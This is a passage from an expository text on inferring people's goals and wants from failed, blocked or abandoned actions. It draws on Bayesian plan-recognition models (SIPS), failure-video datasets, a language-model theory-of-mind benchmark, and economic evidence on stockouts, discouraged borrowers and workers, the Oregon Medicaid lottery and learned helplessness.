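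When the budget runs out, the agent carries out a partial plan that leads to the last situation it chose, then replans from there. It also replans if something happens that the plan did not cover. Mistakes come mostly from the rough estimate, $h$. In the maze with coloured gems behind locked doors, $h$ is the number of squares between the agent and the gem, ignoring walls and doors, so a gem behind two locked doors can look close. An agent that examines only a few dozen situations may use its key on the first door before its search reaches the second.

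### Running the planner backwards

To infer a goal, SIPS keeps a collection of hypotheses, each of which pairs one goal with one partial plan. It then works through the recorded actions in order:

1. It draws goals from a list that the researchers supply, for example ten hypotheses for each gem.
2. For each hypothesis, it runs the simulated agent, but only if the plan does not yet cover the present moment.
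3. It compares the situation that the hypothesis predicts with the one observed, and multiplies the weight of the hypothesis by the probability of that observation.
4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it resamples, which means copying the heavy ones and dropping most of the light ones.
5. It can then revise some of the survivors, either by trying a goal close to where the agent is now or by redoing a plan from the point where it stopped matching the record.

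The probability of a goal $g$ is the share of the total weight held by hypotheses with that goal:

$$P(g \mid \text{record}) \approx \frac{\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Step 2 saves time because SIPS plans a little further only when the agent does, whereas a method that assumes a perfect planner has to solve the whole maze for every gem before the agent's first move. Step 5 can bring back a goal that looked wrong early on and was removed by resampling, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that this step was not needed in their accuracy tests.

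In one of the paper's examples, the agent's goal is the blue gem, which lies behind two doors. Each key can be used only once. When the agent picks up the nearest key, SIPS still treats all three gems as possible goals. The agent then walks past the door to the red gem, and SIPS rules out red. Next, the agent uses its key on the first door towards the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first. It can now never reach the blue gem, but SIPS infers at this point that blue is the goal.

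Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the three gems are equally likely beforehand. Of the simulated short-sighted agents that want the blue gem, 60% open that door, compared with 5% of those that want either of the others. The probability of blue after the door opens is then

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.05 + 0.05} \approx 0.86$$

An agent that sees the whole maze in advance and wants the blue gem would almost never open the door, because doing so ruins its chances. If 1% of such agents open it by accident, the probability that an agent who opens the door wants the blue gem is $0.01/0.11$, or 9%. Whether opening the door is strong evidence for or against that goal therefore depends on which planner the model assumes. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that behaviour alone can't show which planner is right, so SIPS depends on its builders choosing one that resembles the person.

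### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which computes a noisily rational policy for each goal and then calculates how probable the observed actions are under each policy. One version of Bayesian IRL spread its computation evenly over all situations. Another was given the agent's whole path in advance and concentrated on the situations along it. An observer wouldn't know the path in advance, so this version can't be used in practice, but it shows what Bayesian IRL could do with enough computing time.

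The records came from a simulated taxi, the maze, a game where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and a simulated attacker on computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the right goal first after seeing three quarters of a record, and its average computing time per step.

| Task (possible goals) | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, given the path |
|---|---|---|---|
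| Taxi (3) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Maze with gems (3) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling with blocks (5) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on servers (20) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing in the maze and server tasks because its calculations needed more computing time to converge. The aided version ranked the right goal first more often than SIPS in all four tasks by this point. SIPS was ahead in three of them after a quarter of the record, and it also gave the right goal a higher probability. Halfway through the spelling records, it gave the true word an average probability of 0.83, compared with 0.29 for the aided version. SIPS models randomness in planning rather than in every step, so a few steps in one direction count as strong evidence.

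The figures for SIPS are flattering in one respect, because the imperfect records came from the same short-sighted planner, with the same settings, that SIPS uses to explain them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested SIPS on records from other sources. With records from five people, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling game. It did worst, at 43%, on simulated agents that judged their progress in the spelling game very crudely and so behaved almost at random.

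### Do people make the same guesses?

In a pilot study, eight people watched ten records from the maze, six of them failed or inefficient, and judged every six steps which gem the agent wanted. Across all ten records, the correlation with the average human guess was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL given the path.

In one record, the agent seems to head for the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key that it needs to reach the blue one. People switched their guess to blue when it turned back. SIPS did too, and its guesses for this record had a correlation of 0.99 with theirs. But Bayesian IRL kept a high probability on yellow. It assumes that any step can be a random error, so it can explain turning back as a string of errors without inferring a different goal.

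Alanqary and colleagues ran a larger test than the earlier one with eight people. They used answers from 18 people for the maze and 27 for the spelling game, and paid participants according to how much probability they gave to the true goal. They also extended the model to cover slips in carrying out actions and confusion about goals.

In the extended model, the agent follows its plan at each step with probability 0.95 and otherwise does something else at random. In the spelling game, it may also swap its goal for a scrambled version of the same word, with probability 0.2 at each step. It corrects itself with the same probability, so the error lasts five steps on average. Alanqary and colleagues chose these settings because they best fit people's guesses.

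Slips and planning errors lead to different behavior. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys may have made a slip. If they walk to the bus stop before turning back, they probably forgot to plan for the keys. The model can distinguish the two because its slips are independent. Five slips in a row have a probability of at most $0.05^5$, about one in three million, whereas one bad plan can account for all five steps.

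Across 16 records in each task, the correlation between the model and the average person was 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for the spelling game. People recognised "pear" as the goal once the agent had stacked all four letters, even though it had spelled "paer". The Boltzmann model gave more probability to "reap", because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer" than "pear" does. It made the same error in the maze, where it favoured the gem that the agent could still reach.

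The extra detail did not always help. In the maze, simpler models that included only slips matched people slightly better on the records that contained only slips. In the spelling game, the Boltzmann model also matched people well when the agent had planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that random noise explained these mistakes well enough because they wasted only one or two moves. Noise therefore accounts adequately for small errors that people soon correct, but not for lasting ones, such as when the agent locks itself out.

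People did not need to understand a mistake to infer the agent's goal. When asked afterwards, 81% noticed that the agent had made a mistake in the maze and 70% in the spelling game, and nobody reported a mistake where there was none. But they identified slips as slips only 20% of the time. A person can know that someone wanted a gem but be wrong about why they missed it. That would be enough for an observer who only wanted to know the goal of the woman at the clinic, but not for one who wanted to remove whatever was stopping her.

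Each simulated agent in these studies has a single real goal for the whole record, and an agent locked out of its gem does not fetch another one instead. The models therefore cannot represent someone who gives up on a clinic and takes a remedy that she likes less.

### When nobody supplies the list of goals

In both studies, people and programs chose from a short list. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list from the spelling game in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. They told 100 people that the word could be any English word of three to eight letters that could be spelled with the blocks, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities in each game. People typed guesses as the blocks moved and could delete those that no longer seemed likely.

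After each move, the new version of SIPS proposes goals by completing the partial word on the tower, using statistics on which letters tend to go together in English. If someone puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", the program may propose "pink". It then simulates a planner with that goal and checks whether the planner would have made the moves seen so far. If the person next puts "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling "pink" would need the "p" free.

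Proposing goals in this way favours words that come easily to mind, and the program has to correct for that. It gives each new hypothesis the weight

$$w = \frac{P(g)\,P(\text{actions} \mid g)}{Q(g)}$$

where $P(g)$ is how likely the word is beforehand and $Q(g)$ is the probability that the program would propose it. Suppose "pink" and "wink" are equally likely and fit the moves equally well, but the program proposes "pink" 80% of the time and "wink" 20%. Dividing by these numbers gives each "pink" a quarter of the weight of each "wink". There are four times as many of them, so over many proposals the two words end up equal.

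Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how well the program matched people by the overlap between the probabilities each gave to the possible words. For each word, they took the smaller and the larger of the two probabilities, then divided the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones. If people split evenly between "pink" and "wink" while the program gives "pink" a probability of 1, the overlap is $0.5/1.5$, or 0.33.

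| Compared with people's average guesses | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Another group of people | 0.44 |
| Proposing words and checking them against a planner | 0.33–0.36 |
| Checking every possible word against a planner | 0.31 |
| Proposing words without checking them | 0.30–0.32 |

The programs differ only slightly in how well they match people, and all of them match people much less closely than people match each other. The program that matched people best tracked only two words at a time, which suggests that people do not go through long lists. People also seem to check their ideas against the agent's actions. In games designed so that the obvious word did not fit the moves, they were considerably more accurate than the program that only completed words.

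This program still needs a dictionary, the frequency of each word and the rules for moving blocks. More importantly, none of the 16 games ended in failure. They covered easy words, obvious words that the moves ruled out, misleading openings and uncommon words. The games therefore don't show whether this program, which has no fixed list of goals, can handle failure as the program with a fixed list does.

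How the program generates possible goals would also matter at the clinic. If people on that road are usually treated, a program that completes familiar patterns would soon propose treatment as the goal. But if the clinic has been shut for as long as the records go back, no recorded journey ends in treatment, so the program would have no pattern to complete.

### Videos of real failures

The maze and block tasks are simple and controlled, and their designers know the true goal. The internet has many examples of real failures. In *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) collected 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours in all, from YouTube compilations of "fail" videos. The clips show people falling off rafts, walking into barriers and losing games. Earlier video collections mostly show people succeeding, which makes it hard for a program to learn the difference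 between what someone does and what they mean to do.

Epstein and colleagues paid three online workers per clip to mark the moment when the action starts to go wrong, and removed clips in which most workers saw no failure. The workers' marks typically differed by about half a second, and the median clip lasts 7.6 seconds. Networks were then tested on sorting one-second pieces of video into intended action, unintended action and the change from one to the other. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. A network first trained on Kinetics, a large collection of labelled and mostly successful actions, was right 64% of the time, and one that learned only from the failure videos was right 59% of the time. A crude measure of the amount of movement reached 44%, so sudden motion explains only part of the networks' success. Epstein and colleagues conclude that there is still a large gap between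 these networks and the agreement among people.

A year later, in *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) tried to infer the goal from the moment of failure. They asked workers two questions about 8,079 of these videos: "What was the goal in this video?" and "What went wrong?" A language program reduced each answer to a subject, a verb and an object. For example, a description of someone trying to win a game might become "athlete wins game".

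The network split each video into one-second pieces and related them to each other. It learned to tell whether each piece came before, during or after the moment of failure, and whether the pieces were in a sensible order or came from different videos. This raised its accuracy at sorting pieces of video to 77.9%. Epstein and Vondrick then froze the network and trained a simple layer on top of it to produce the subject, verb and object, which the network had not seen while it learned to represent video. For pieces before the failure, the right answer was the goal, and for pieces after it, what went wrong.

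| Basis for the prediction | Right word, average over subject, verb and object | All three words right |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on failures, relating the pieces | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| Earlier network trained on failures | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Network trained on Kinetics | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| Random features | 30.4% | 1.4% |

These numbers support a weaker claim than Epstein and Vondrick's statement that learning from failures is crucial for learning about goals. Random features got 30.4% of the words right, presumably because some words, such as the most common subjects, recur often. Training on failures added about six points. When each network had five guesses at the whole triple, the one trained on Kinetics did better than Epstein and Vondrick's (16.5% against 14.4%). The scores also combine goals with descriptions of failures, so they don't show how well the network identifies goals alone.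 Epstein and Vondrick give no score for people on the same task.

The labels are also a problem because workers guessed the goals from watching the videos, and nobody asked the people in them. A network that reproduced the labels perfectly would match observers' guesses, which may differ from what the person wanted. Those guesses will usually be right about a man who trips while jumping off a raft, but they may be wrong about someone who walks towards a clinic and turns round.

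Epstein and Vondrick also tried to recover the goal from the failed part of a video. They change the network's internal representation of the failure, $\phi$, in small steps until the network classifies it as intended action. The changed version, $\phi'$, has to keep this cost low:

$$J = \max\big(0,\; C(\phi') - C(\phi)\big) + 2\sum_i F(\phi'_i)$$

$F$ is large when a piece of video still looks unintended, and $C$ is large when the pieces don't form a sensible sequence. The first term is zero as long as the new version is at least as coherent as the original. This term stops the method from replacing a failed jump with an unrelated success, such as making an omelette, which would also look intended.

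After this correction, the simple layer's top five guesses included the workers' stated goal 1.6 percentage points more often and the stated failure 3.3 points less often. With the network trained on Kinetics, the same procedure increased the rate for the goal by 0.4 points and reduced the rate for the failure by 0.3. These changes are in the right direction, but the gains are small. The method also finds the nearest action that looks intended, which may not be the one the person was attempting.

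This approach would not detect the woman's failure, because it depends on a moment when action stops being intentional. She walks to the door on purpose and, finding it shut, goes home on purpose. A network trained on compilations of people falling over gets many examples of people losing their balance, but probably few of people being turned away.

### Language models and Meltzoff's task

By the time language models are tested on such questions, they have been trained on many stories about people who don't get what they want. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, January 2026) contains 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, based on 46 psychological tasks. One of these is Meltzoff's failed-acts task, rewritten as 105 questions about short stories.

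In the printed example, a man named Kazuha swings a sword in front of some bamboo, narrowly misses it and scratches a passing white cat. He believes he did not achieve his goal. The model must choose whether to achieve it for him by cutting the bamboo with an axe, cracking a whip, killing the cat with a kitchen knife or performing a sword dance. The option to kill the cat is a good trap because a reader who mistakes the outcome for the goal would choose it.

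Even so, the task is easier than Meltzoff's, because the model is told that the attempt failed and the completed act is one of four options. A model could also pick the axe simply because people cut bamboo. Huang and colleagues made the same objection to Meltzoff's experiment.

Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, the newest from late 2025. They plot accuracy on this task but do not give the exact figures. Across all 46 tasks, the best models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got more than 80% right, and the Llama 2 models of 2023 got between 45% and 55%. Laboratories have since released stronger models, so these scores describe the field only as of the end of 2025. Models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which may have lowered some of their scores.

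The closest thing to a human baseline is the agreement between annotators. Two trained graduate students answered each question separately, and they chose the same answer to 95.8% of the Meltzoff questions. This shows that the questions are clear, but it doesn't measure how well ordinary people would answer them. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, helped write the questions and proposed answers to them, which may give it an advantage.

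Two of the other tasks are more relevant to blocked wants. In the "multiple desires" task, something interrupts a person's plan, and the model has to infer that the person still wants the same thing. A boy is thinking about how to spend some money he found when his aunt asks him to help pick apples, and the right answer is that he will go to the shop afterwards. The models averaged about 95% on this task, but the story mentions the want, and the interruption only delays it.

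The "see-know" task tests whether a model can tell what a character knows from what the character has seen. GPT-5.1 got only 62% right, compared with 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children master later than the see-know task. This weakness matters in the clinic example, because an observer has to work out whether the woman had heard that the clinic was shut. A model that handles stories about disappointment well but is bad at tracking who saw the notice on the door could give a fluent but wrong account of what she wanted.

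All of this concerns written stories. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that turning visual tasks into text loses some of the original content. The writer of a story has already picked out the relevant events, but a model watching a video has to notice that the sword was meant for the bamboo.

### What each model has to be given

The programs reach their answers from very different starting points, and much of the work lies in what people hand to them.

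| Model | The world and its obstacles | Possible goals | Information from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPS | Complete map, with doors, keys and rules | List of 3 to 20 | Settings of the planner |
| Alanqary and colleagues | Complete map, which the agent also knows | List of 3 or 5 | Settings fitted to people's guesses |
| SIPS without a list | Positions of the blocks and rules for moving them | Dictionary with word frequencies | Settings fitted to people's guesses |
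| Epstein and Vondrick's network | Video only | Words from the workers' answers | Moment of failure, goals and what went wrong |
| Language models in CogToM | Story in words | Four answers | A statement, in the printed example, that the attempt failed |

In the woman's case, the map is the hardest requirement to meet. SIPS needs a map that shows where the locks are, and somebody has to have checked them. Alanqary and colleagues also assume that the agent has the same map as the observer, so their agents make mistakes only because they think too little about what they know, never because they are misinformed. They cite others' work on people with mistaken beliefs about their surroundings but leave such errors out of their own model.

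Suppose an observer uses a program like SIPS to infer whether a woman wants treatment at a clinic. The program's map correctly shows that the clinic is shut, but the woman hasn't heard. The program simulates a woman who has the same map but plans only a few steps ahead and judges distances as if nothing were locked, so she usually sets out anyway if she wants treatment. Say she sets out on 80% of days if she wants treatment and on 5% if she doesn't, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Seeing the real woman walk to the clinic once then raises the probability that she wants treatment to 94%. This conclusion is right, but the program wrongly attributes her walk to poor planning.

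She then stays at home because she now knows the door is locked. In the program's model, a woman who wants treatment is likely to keep setting out, so each day at home multiplies the odds that she wants it by $0.20/0.95$. After four such days, the probability that she wants treatment falls to 3%, even though the map has shown the locked door from the start.

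## Records of blocked and abandoned wants

The programs in the last section misjudged what the woman wanted once she stopped walking to a clinic she knew was shut. Many records from ordinary life also end with people no longer trying, because obstacles can last for years and people adapt to them. Shops, lenders, labour statisticians and public insurers hold such records, and economists have found several ways to use them to estimate what people would have done without the obstacle.

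### What shoppers wanted when the shelf was empty

When a shop runs out of a product, its sales fall to zero although people still want it. Some customers leave with nothing and others buy a substitute, so the sales record understates demand for the missing product and overstates demand for the substitutes.

Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff (2012), in *Estimating Primary Demand for Substitutable Products from Sales Transaction Data*, estimate first-choice demand, meaning what customers would have bought if every product had been on the shelf. Their method needs the sales, a list of which products were available in each period, and the seller's share of the market. It assumes that a customer chooses product $j$ with probability

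$$P_j = \frac{v_j}{1 + \sum_{i \text{ on the shelf}} v_i}$$

where $v_j$ measures how attractive the product is and the 1 stands for buying nothing. This is the formula for noisy rationality again, with $v_j$ in place of the exponential. The sum covers only the products that customers could actually buy, which is the correction that the learner at the clinic needed.

Suppose a bakery sells 20 white loaves and 10 rye loaves on Monday. On Tuesday it has no white bread and sells 20 rye loaves. Rye looks more popular over the two days, with 30 loaves sold to 20 white. The bakery also knows that three quarters of its potential customers buy something when both are in stock. Since buying nothing has a weight of 1, the weights of the two loaves must add up to 3.

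The method starts from the sales totals, which give weights of 1.2 for white and 1.8 for rye. It then alternates between two steps. In one, it uses the weights to estimate how many customers had each loaf as their first choice. For Tuesday, these estimates are

$$\text{white: } \frac{1.2}{4}\times\frac{2.8}{1.8}\times 20 \approx 9.3 \qquad\qquad \text{rye: } \frac{2.8}{4}\times 20 = 14$$

Here 4 is the total weight of all the options on a normal day, 2.8 is the total weight of what was left on Tuesday, and 20 is Tuesday's sales. The other step recalculates the weights from the new totals. Repeating the steps moves the estimates towards a stable answer.

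| | White | Rye |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 20 | 30 |
| After one round | 29 | 24 |
| After two rounds | 34 | 22 |
| After three rounds | 37 | 21 |
| Final estimate | 40 | 20 |

The final estimate implies that 20 people came for white bread on Tuesday, of whom 10 bought rye instead and 10 left. A common shortcut in the airline industry is to scale up each product's sales to make up for the time it was unavailable. That would give 40 white loaves but 30 rye ones, so it would double-count the 10 customers who switched.

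The answer depends on the method's assumption that people who can't get their first choice divide among the remaining options in proportion to the weights. If the white-bread customers would never eat rye, Tuesday's extra rye sales must have come from a larger crowd of rye customers, and we can't rule that out from the sales alone. Vulcano and colleagues give the example of a traveller who finds the 7 a.m. flight full and probably won't take the one at 7 p.m. The market share matters less. If the bakery wrongly put it at 86% instead of 75%, the estimates would be 37 and 19, and white would still be about twice as popular as rye.

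The method did well in a simulation in which the seller withdrew the most popular of five products first. The last column below, calculated from the simulation's settings, shows what the simulated customers would have bought on average if all five products had stayed on sale.

| Product | Periods on sale, out of 15 | Sales | Estimated first-choice demand | Average demand under the true settings |
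|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 208 | 224 |
| 2 | 6 | 72 | 166 | 157 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 81 | 90 |
| 4 | 12 | 64 | 48 | 45 |
| 5 | 15 | 26 | 11 | 11 |

Ranking the five products by sales puts the best one fourth. The method ranks all five correctly and comes close to the true amounts, but the test gave it the correct market share and used simulated customers who followed its assumptions exactly.

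Vulcano and colleagues applied the method to real customers of an airline with two daily flights and of a shop selling six similar products. It reproduced the recorded sales better than three other methods, but that doesn't show what the customers who left would have bought, which nobody knows. For the airline, the estimated share of demand lost was 42% if travellers considered both flights. If each traveller considered only one, it was 33% for one flight and 86% for the other. The result therefore depends heavily on which options the researcher assumes people considered, as it did for the shopper and the peanuts in the study by Freedman and colleagues.

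The list of available products can also be wrong. Vulcano and colleagues cite a study by DeHoratius and Raman that found errors in 65% of 370,000 stock records at a large US retailer. If the records show a product in stock when it is missing from the shelf, its zero sales look like a lack of interest.

Conlon and Mortimer (2008), in *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability*, used records from 54 vending machines that reported their stock by wireless every four hours. When a snack ran out between two reports, they couldn't tell which of the other sales came before that moment and which came after. Discarding those periods would have biased the results, because snacks run out when demand is high. Instead, they used their demand model to estimate how likely each possible moment was, and divided the sales accordingly. Correcting for empty slots raised the estimate of profit lost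 to them by 8% to 12%.

Empty slots are also useful evidence, because when they occur depends partly on the chance order in which customers arrive. The same machine serves similar people with and without a given snack, so the researchers can see what buyers do when that snack runs out. This works because the obstacle is temporary. Vulcano and colleagues drop any product that never sold, and their method estimates zero arrivals in any period without sales. The same method would drop a clinic that was shut throughout the records, and would estimate no demand in a village where everyone had given up.

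### Refused and discouraged borrowers

When a customer leaves because a shelf is empty, the store has no record of what they wanted. A bank often has a record of the loans it refused, but not of the people who didn't apply because they expected a refusal. In a 1990 paper, the economist Tullio Jappelli counted both groups as credit constrained and, using a 1983 Federal Reserve survey, found that they made up 19% of US households. Many later studies have used his definition.

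*The Credit-Constrained Consumer* (Perraudin and Sørensen, 1992) used the same survey to divide 2,700 households headed by people aged 60 or under into four groups. Lenders had granted credit to 1,577 households and had either refused another 513 or given them less than they wanted. Another 551 did not want credit, and only 59 had been discouraged from applying. Households that were refused or given less than they wanted outnumbered discouraged ones by almost nine to one.

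That ratio depends heavily on the definition. Perraudin and Sørensen counted a household as discouraged only if it had no consumer debt and no recent refusal, so a family that was paying off a car and was afraid to ask for another loan was counted as successful. The two groups can also be much closer in size. A national survey of small businesses estimated that in 1987–88, 4.2% of firms were discouraged from applying for credit, while 4.3% applied and failed to get the money, at least at first. A learner that looked only at those firms' loan applications would have missed about as many blocked borrowers as it found.

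Perraudin and Sørensen also model the decision to apply. Their household applies if

$$\text{gain from the loan} > \frac{d}{P}$$

where $d$ is the trouble of applying and $P$ is the chance of approval. If the trouble is worth 1, a household with a 50% chance applies whenever the loan is worth more than 2 to it, but a household with a 5% chance applies only if the loan is worth more than 20. Staying away is thus weak evidence about what people want when they expect a refusal, as in the calculation for the woman at the clinic.

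This model can correct misreadings. Jappelli had found that education affects a household's chances of being credit constrained. Perraudin and Sørensen find that education changes how costly people find it to apply but has no reliable effect on the lender's decision. However, the model uses only the ratio of the cost of applying to the chance of approval. A cost of 1 with a 5% chance gives the same threshold as a cost of 4 with a 20% chance, so the data can't distinguish a household that dislikes applying from one that is pessimistic about approval. To separate the two, Perraudin and Sørensen assume that people know their chances.

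Some people want credit but don't apply because they expect to be refused. Ladeira (2023), in *Discouragement in Consumer Credit Markets*, estimates from US survey data that about 44% of these discouraged borrowers would have got a credit card if they had applied. The other 56% were right to expect a refusal. Both groups wanted credit, but they need different help. Telling people their chances would be enough for the first group and would do nothing for the second. In a New York Federal Reserve survey reported by Zafar, Livingston and van der Klaauw, both rejected and discouraged borrowers put their own chance of missing a loan payment within three months at 35% to 40% on average, well above other households. So discouraged borrowers seem to know that, like rejected ones, they are more likely than other households to miss payments, which matters to lenders.

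Counting refused and discouraged borrowers can miss some people who are constrained and include others who are not. *Borrowing constraints and the Survey of Consumer Finances* argues that people who expect a limit also ask for less. Someone who wants $10,000, asks for $4,000 and gets it is counted as unconstrained. Among people borrowing to buy durable goods, such as cars, *Who is Credit Constrained Among Denied or Discouraged Borrowers?* (2012) finds that some households Jappelli's definition counts as constrained did have access to credit, and that the measure mostly reflects how hard they had shopped for a loan. A person who tries five lenders has more opportunities to be refused than a person who tries one. Perraudin and Sørensen note that 24% of the refused households in the 1983 survey had applied again and got what they wanted.

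One way to estimate the size of a blocked want is to look at similar people who were not blocked. Cox and Jappelli's *The Effect Of Borrowing Constraints On Consumer Liabilities* uses the unconstrained households in the 1983 survey to estimate how much a household of a given kind wants to borrow. For the constrained households, it predicts 75% more debt than they had. Like learning from neighbours who could get into the clinic, this method underestimates the gap if the people who want unusually large loans are also the ones lenders refuse.

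The discouraged group is visible only because interviewers asked about it. In 1983 they asked whether people had "thought of applying for a loan" but changed their minds because they feared a refusal. The answers record attempts that stopped at the planning stage. A household that had long ago stopped thinking about loans would truthfully answer no, and if it had no debts, Perraudin and Sørensen would count it among those that did not want credit. Their finding that Black households were less prone to want credit than white ones should therefore be read with caution. They also find that lenders refused Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same income and wealth, and people who expect worse treatment may drop the idea sooner.

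### People who have stopped looking for work

Labour statistics also have to account for people who want work but have stopped looking for it. To count as unemployed in the United States, people without a job must generally have looked for one in the past four weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics separately counts discouraged workers, who want a job, could take one and have looked within the past year, but have stopped because they believe there is no work for them. In June 2025 there were 637,000 discouraged workers, compared with about 7 million unemployed people.

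Discouragement looks minor in these figures partly because they count only people who have recently looked for work. Someone who gave up two years ago isn't counted, however much they would like a job. The same survey also asks people outside the labour force whether they want a job, and about 6 million said yes in June 2025. Roughly a tenth of them were counted as discouraged workers. Many of the rest were ill, studying or caring for someone, which are also constraints, although of a different kind.

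People can easily tell an interviewer that they want work, so their answers need checking against later behaviour. In 1999, Stephen Jones and Craig Riddell did this with Canadian data on people who said they wanted work but weren't looking for it. These people moved into jobs less often than the unemployed, but more often than people outside the labour force who said they did not want work. This is a difference between groups, so it can't show whether a particular person who stayed out of work had lost interest or had found nothing.

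### A lottery that removed the obstacle

A cleaner test would take people who have tried to get something, remove the obstacle for some of them at random, and see who takes it. The US state of Oregon did almost exactly this in 2008, when it had room for more low-income adults in a Medicaid (public health insurance) programme that had taken no new members for several years. Almost 90,000 people joined a waiting list within about five weeks, and the state drew roughly 35,000 of them by lottery. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues reported the results in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (2012).

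Winning only gave people the right to apply. About 60% of the winners sent back the application, and the state found about half of those applicants ineligible, mostly because their recent income was too high. That left about 30% of the winners with insurance.

A learner that treated enrolment as the only sign of wanting insurance would conclude that 70% of the winners had not wanted it. But about 30% of the winners had both joined the list and applied, and were stopped by an income rule. Their attempts are evidence that they wanted it. The 40% or so who never returned the form are harder to interpret. Some may have found other insurance or moved house, and some may have struggled to complete the paperwork within the 45 days allowed. Others may never have wanted the insurance much.

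The full application also took more effort than joining the list, which required only a short form. Under Perraudin and Sørensen's rule, even a slight want justifies an attempt that takes almost no effort. Returning the application is therefore stronger evidence of a want than joining the list, but not returning it is weaker evidence against a want than not joining the list would have been. Attempts predicted wants fairly well here, since at least 60% of the people who made the easier attempt went on to make the harder one when they had the chance.

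The lottery also revealed wants that weren't on the application forms. In the first year, insurance raised the probability of an outpatient visit to a doctor or clinic by about 35%, and of a hospital admission by about 30%, compared with similar people who had lost the draw. Because chance decided who won, differences in health or attitude between winners and losers can't explain the gap. Before the lottery, a record of these people's visits would have suggested that they wanted less medical care than they did.

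Even this test included only people who had made an attempt by joining the list. Low-income adults who had never heard of the list, or who saw no point in joining it, were not in the draw, and they might have behaved differently if they had won.

### When people stop trying

People who face an obstacle for long enough may stop trying because they sensibly conclude that it is still there, as the woman does when she stays at home. But repeated failure may also reduce effort in a way that outlasts the obstacle, and in that case even a lottery win might not lead to an attempt.

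The best-known evidence comes from experiments on dogs, which Steven Maier and Martin Seligman published in 1967. Some dogs received electric shocks that they could stop by pressing a panel with their heads. Others received the same shocks but could not stop them. A day later, the researchers put the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the dogs that could stop the earlier shocks soon learned to jump, but most of the others lay down and endured the new ones. Maier and Seligman called this learned helplessness, because they thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered.

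*Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, a 2016 review by Steven Maier and Martin Seligman, reverses their original theory that animals learn to be helpless. Later work, mostly on rats, indicates that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged harm, and that a group of serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem drives it. Animals instead learn that they have control, and when they do, part of the prefrontal cortex calms those cells. Rats that could stop electric shocks became as passive as rats that could not if researchers switched off that part of the cortex during the experiment.

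Nobody would conclude from the dogs' passivity that they had stopped minding the shocks. Seligman, Maier and James Geer showed in 1968 that the dogs could recover. They repeatedly dragged passive dogs over the barrier on a leash until the dogs began to jump by themselves. The dogs' passivity had not shown whether they wanted to escape, and they began trying again because they experienced success, not merely because nothing blocked them. A woman who gives up on a clinic that has been closed for months is in a very different situation, and she has probably learned something true about her chances of getting in. The experiments show that effort can disappear while the want remains, but not how often this happens to people.

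*Poverty and Aspirations Failure* (2016), by Patricio Dalton, Sayantan Ghosal and Anandi Mani, presents a model in which people measure their results against an aspiration, and a higher aspiration makes effort more worthwhile. What people achieve also shapes what they aspire to next, but they overlook this when deciding how hard to try.

| | Little effort | Much effort |
|---|---|---|
| Low aspiration | 2 | 1 |
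| High aspiration | 0 | 3 |

A person with a low aspiration gets 2 from little effort and 1 from much effort, so they make little effort, and the modest result keeps their aspiration low. A high aspiration with much effort would be worth 3, but they never consider it because their aspiration seems fixed. Now suppose a richer person gets 2 more from much effort at either aspiration level. Starting from the same low aspiration, that person compares 2 with 3, makes much effort and ends up with a high aspiration. Both people value results in the same way and wrongly treat their aspiration as fixed, but only the poorer one stays at little effort and a low aspiration.

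Dalton and colleagues conclude that low aspirations can result from poverty as well as prolong it. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how many people this applies to. If it is right about some people, a learner that inferred a weak want from their weak effort would mistake the effects of poverty for a preference.

If we define a want as what someone would choose once a constraint is lifted, the result may depend on how long after the change we ask. A woman with low aspirations might stay at home on the day a clinic opens, then go a few months later after seeing her neighbours come back cured. Her want had faded in the sense that she would not have acted on it at first, but what she valued had not changed.

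These cases all look the same while the clinic is shut, because she stays at home in each one. Her behavior after it opens can distinguish them if someone records whether she knew it was open and whether she went back after a first successful visit.

| | Told that the clinic is open | Taken there once and treated |
|---|---|---|
| She wants treatment but thought the clinic was shut | Goes | Goes again |
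| She wants treatment but has stopped trying | Stays at home | Goes again |
| She no longer wants treatment | Stays at home | Does not go again |

Information alone is enough to tell the first woman from the other two, and a single treated visit is enough to tell the second from the third. A health service could randomly assign people to get a message, an escorted visit or neither, so that differences between the groups would not simply reflect who was keen. Real people would be harder to tell apart. Someone who wants treatment may stay at home after a message because she doesn't believe it, and someone who has been treated may not go back because she is well.

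A successful visit can also create a new want. One of the people in Nepal who think hospital treatment is useless might change their mind after a cure, and would then look just like the woman who had stopped trying. To tell a revived want from a new one, we need a record of what people did when they still thought they had a chance. For the woman, that record is her first walk to the clinic, before she knew it was shut.
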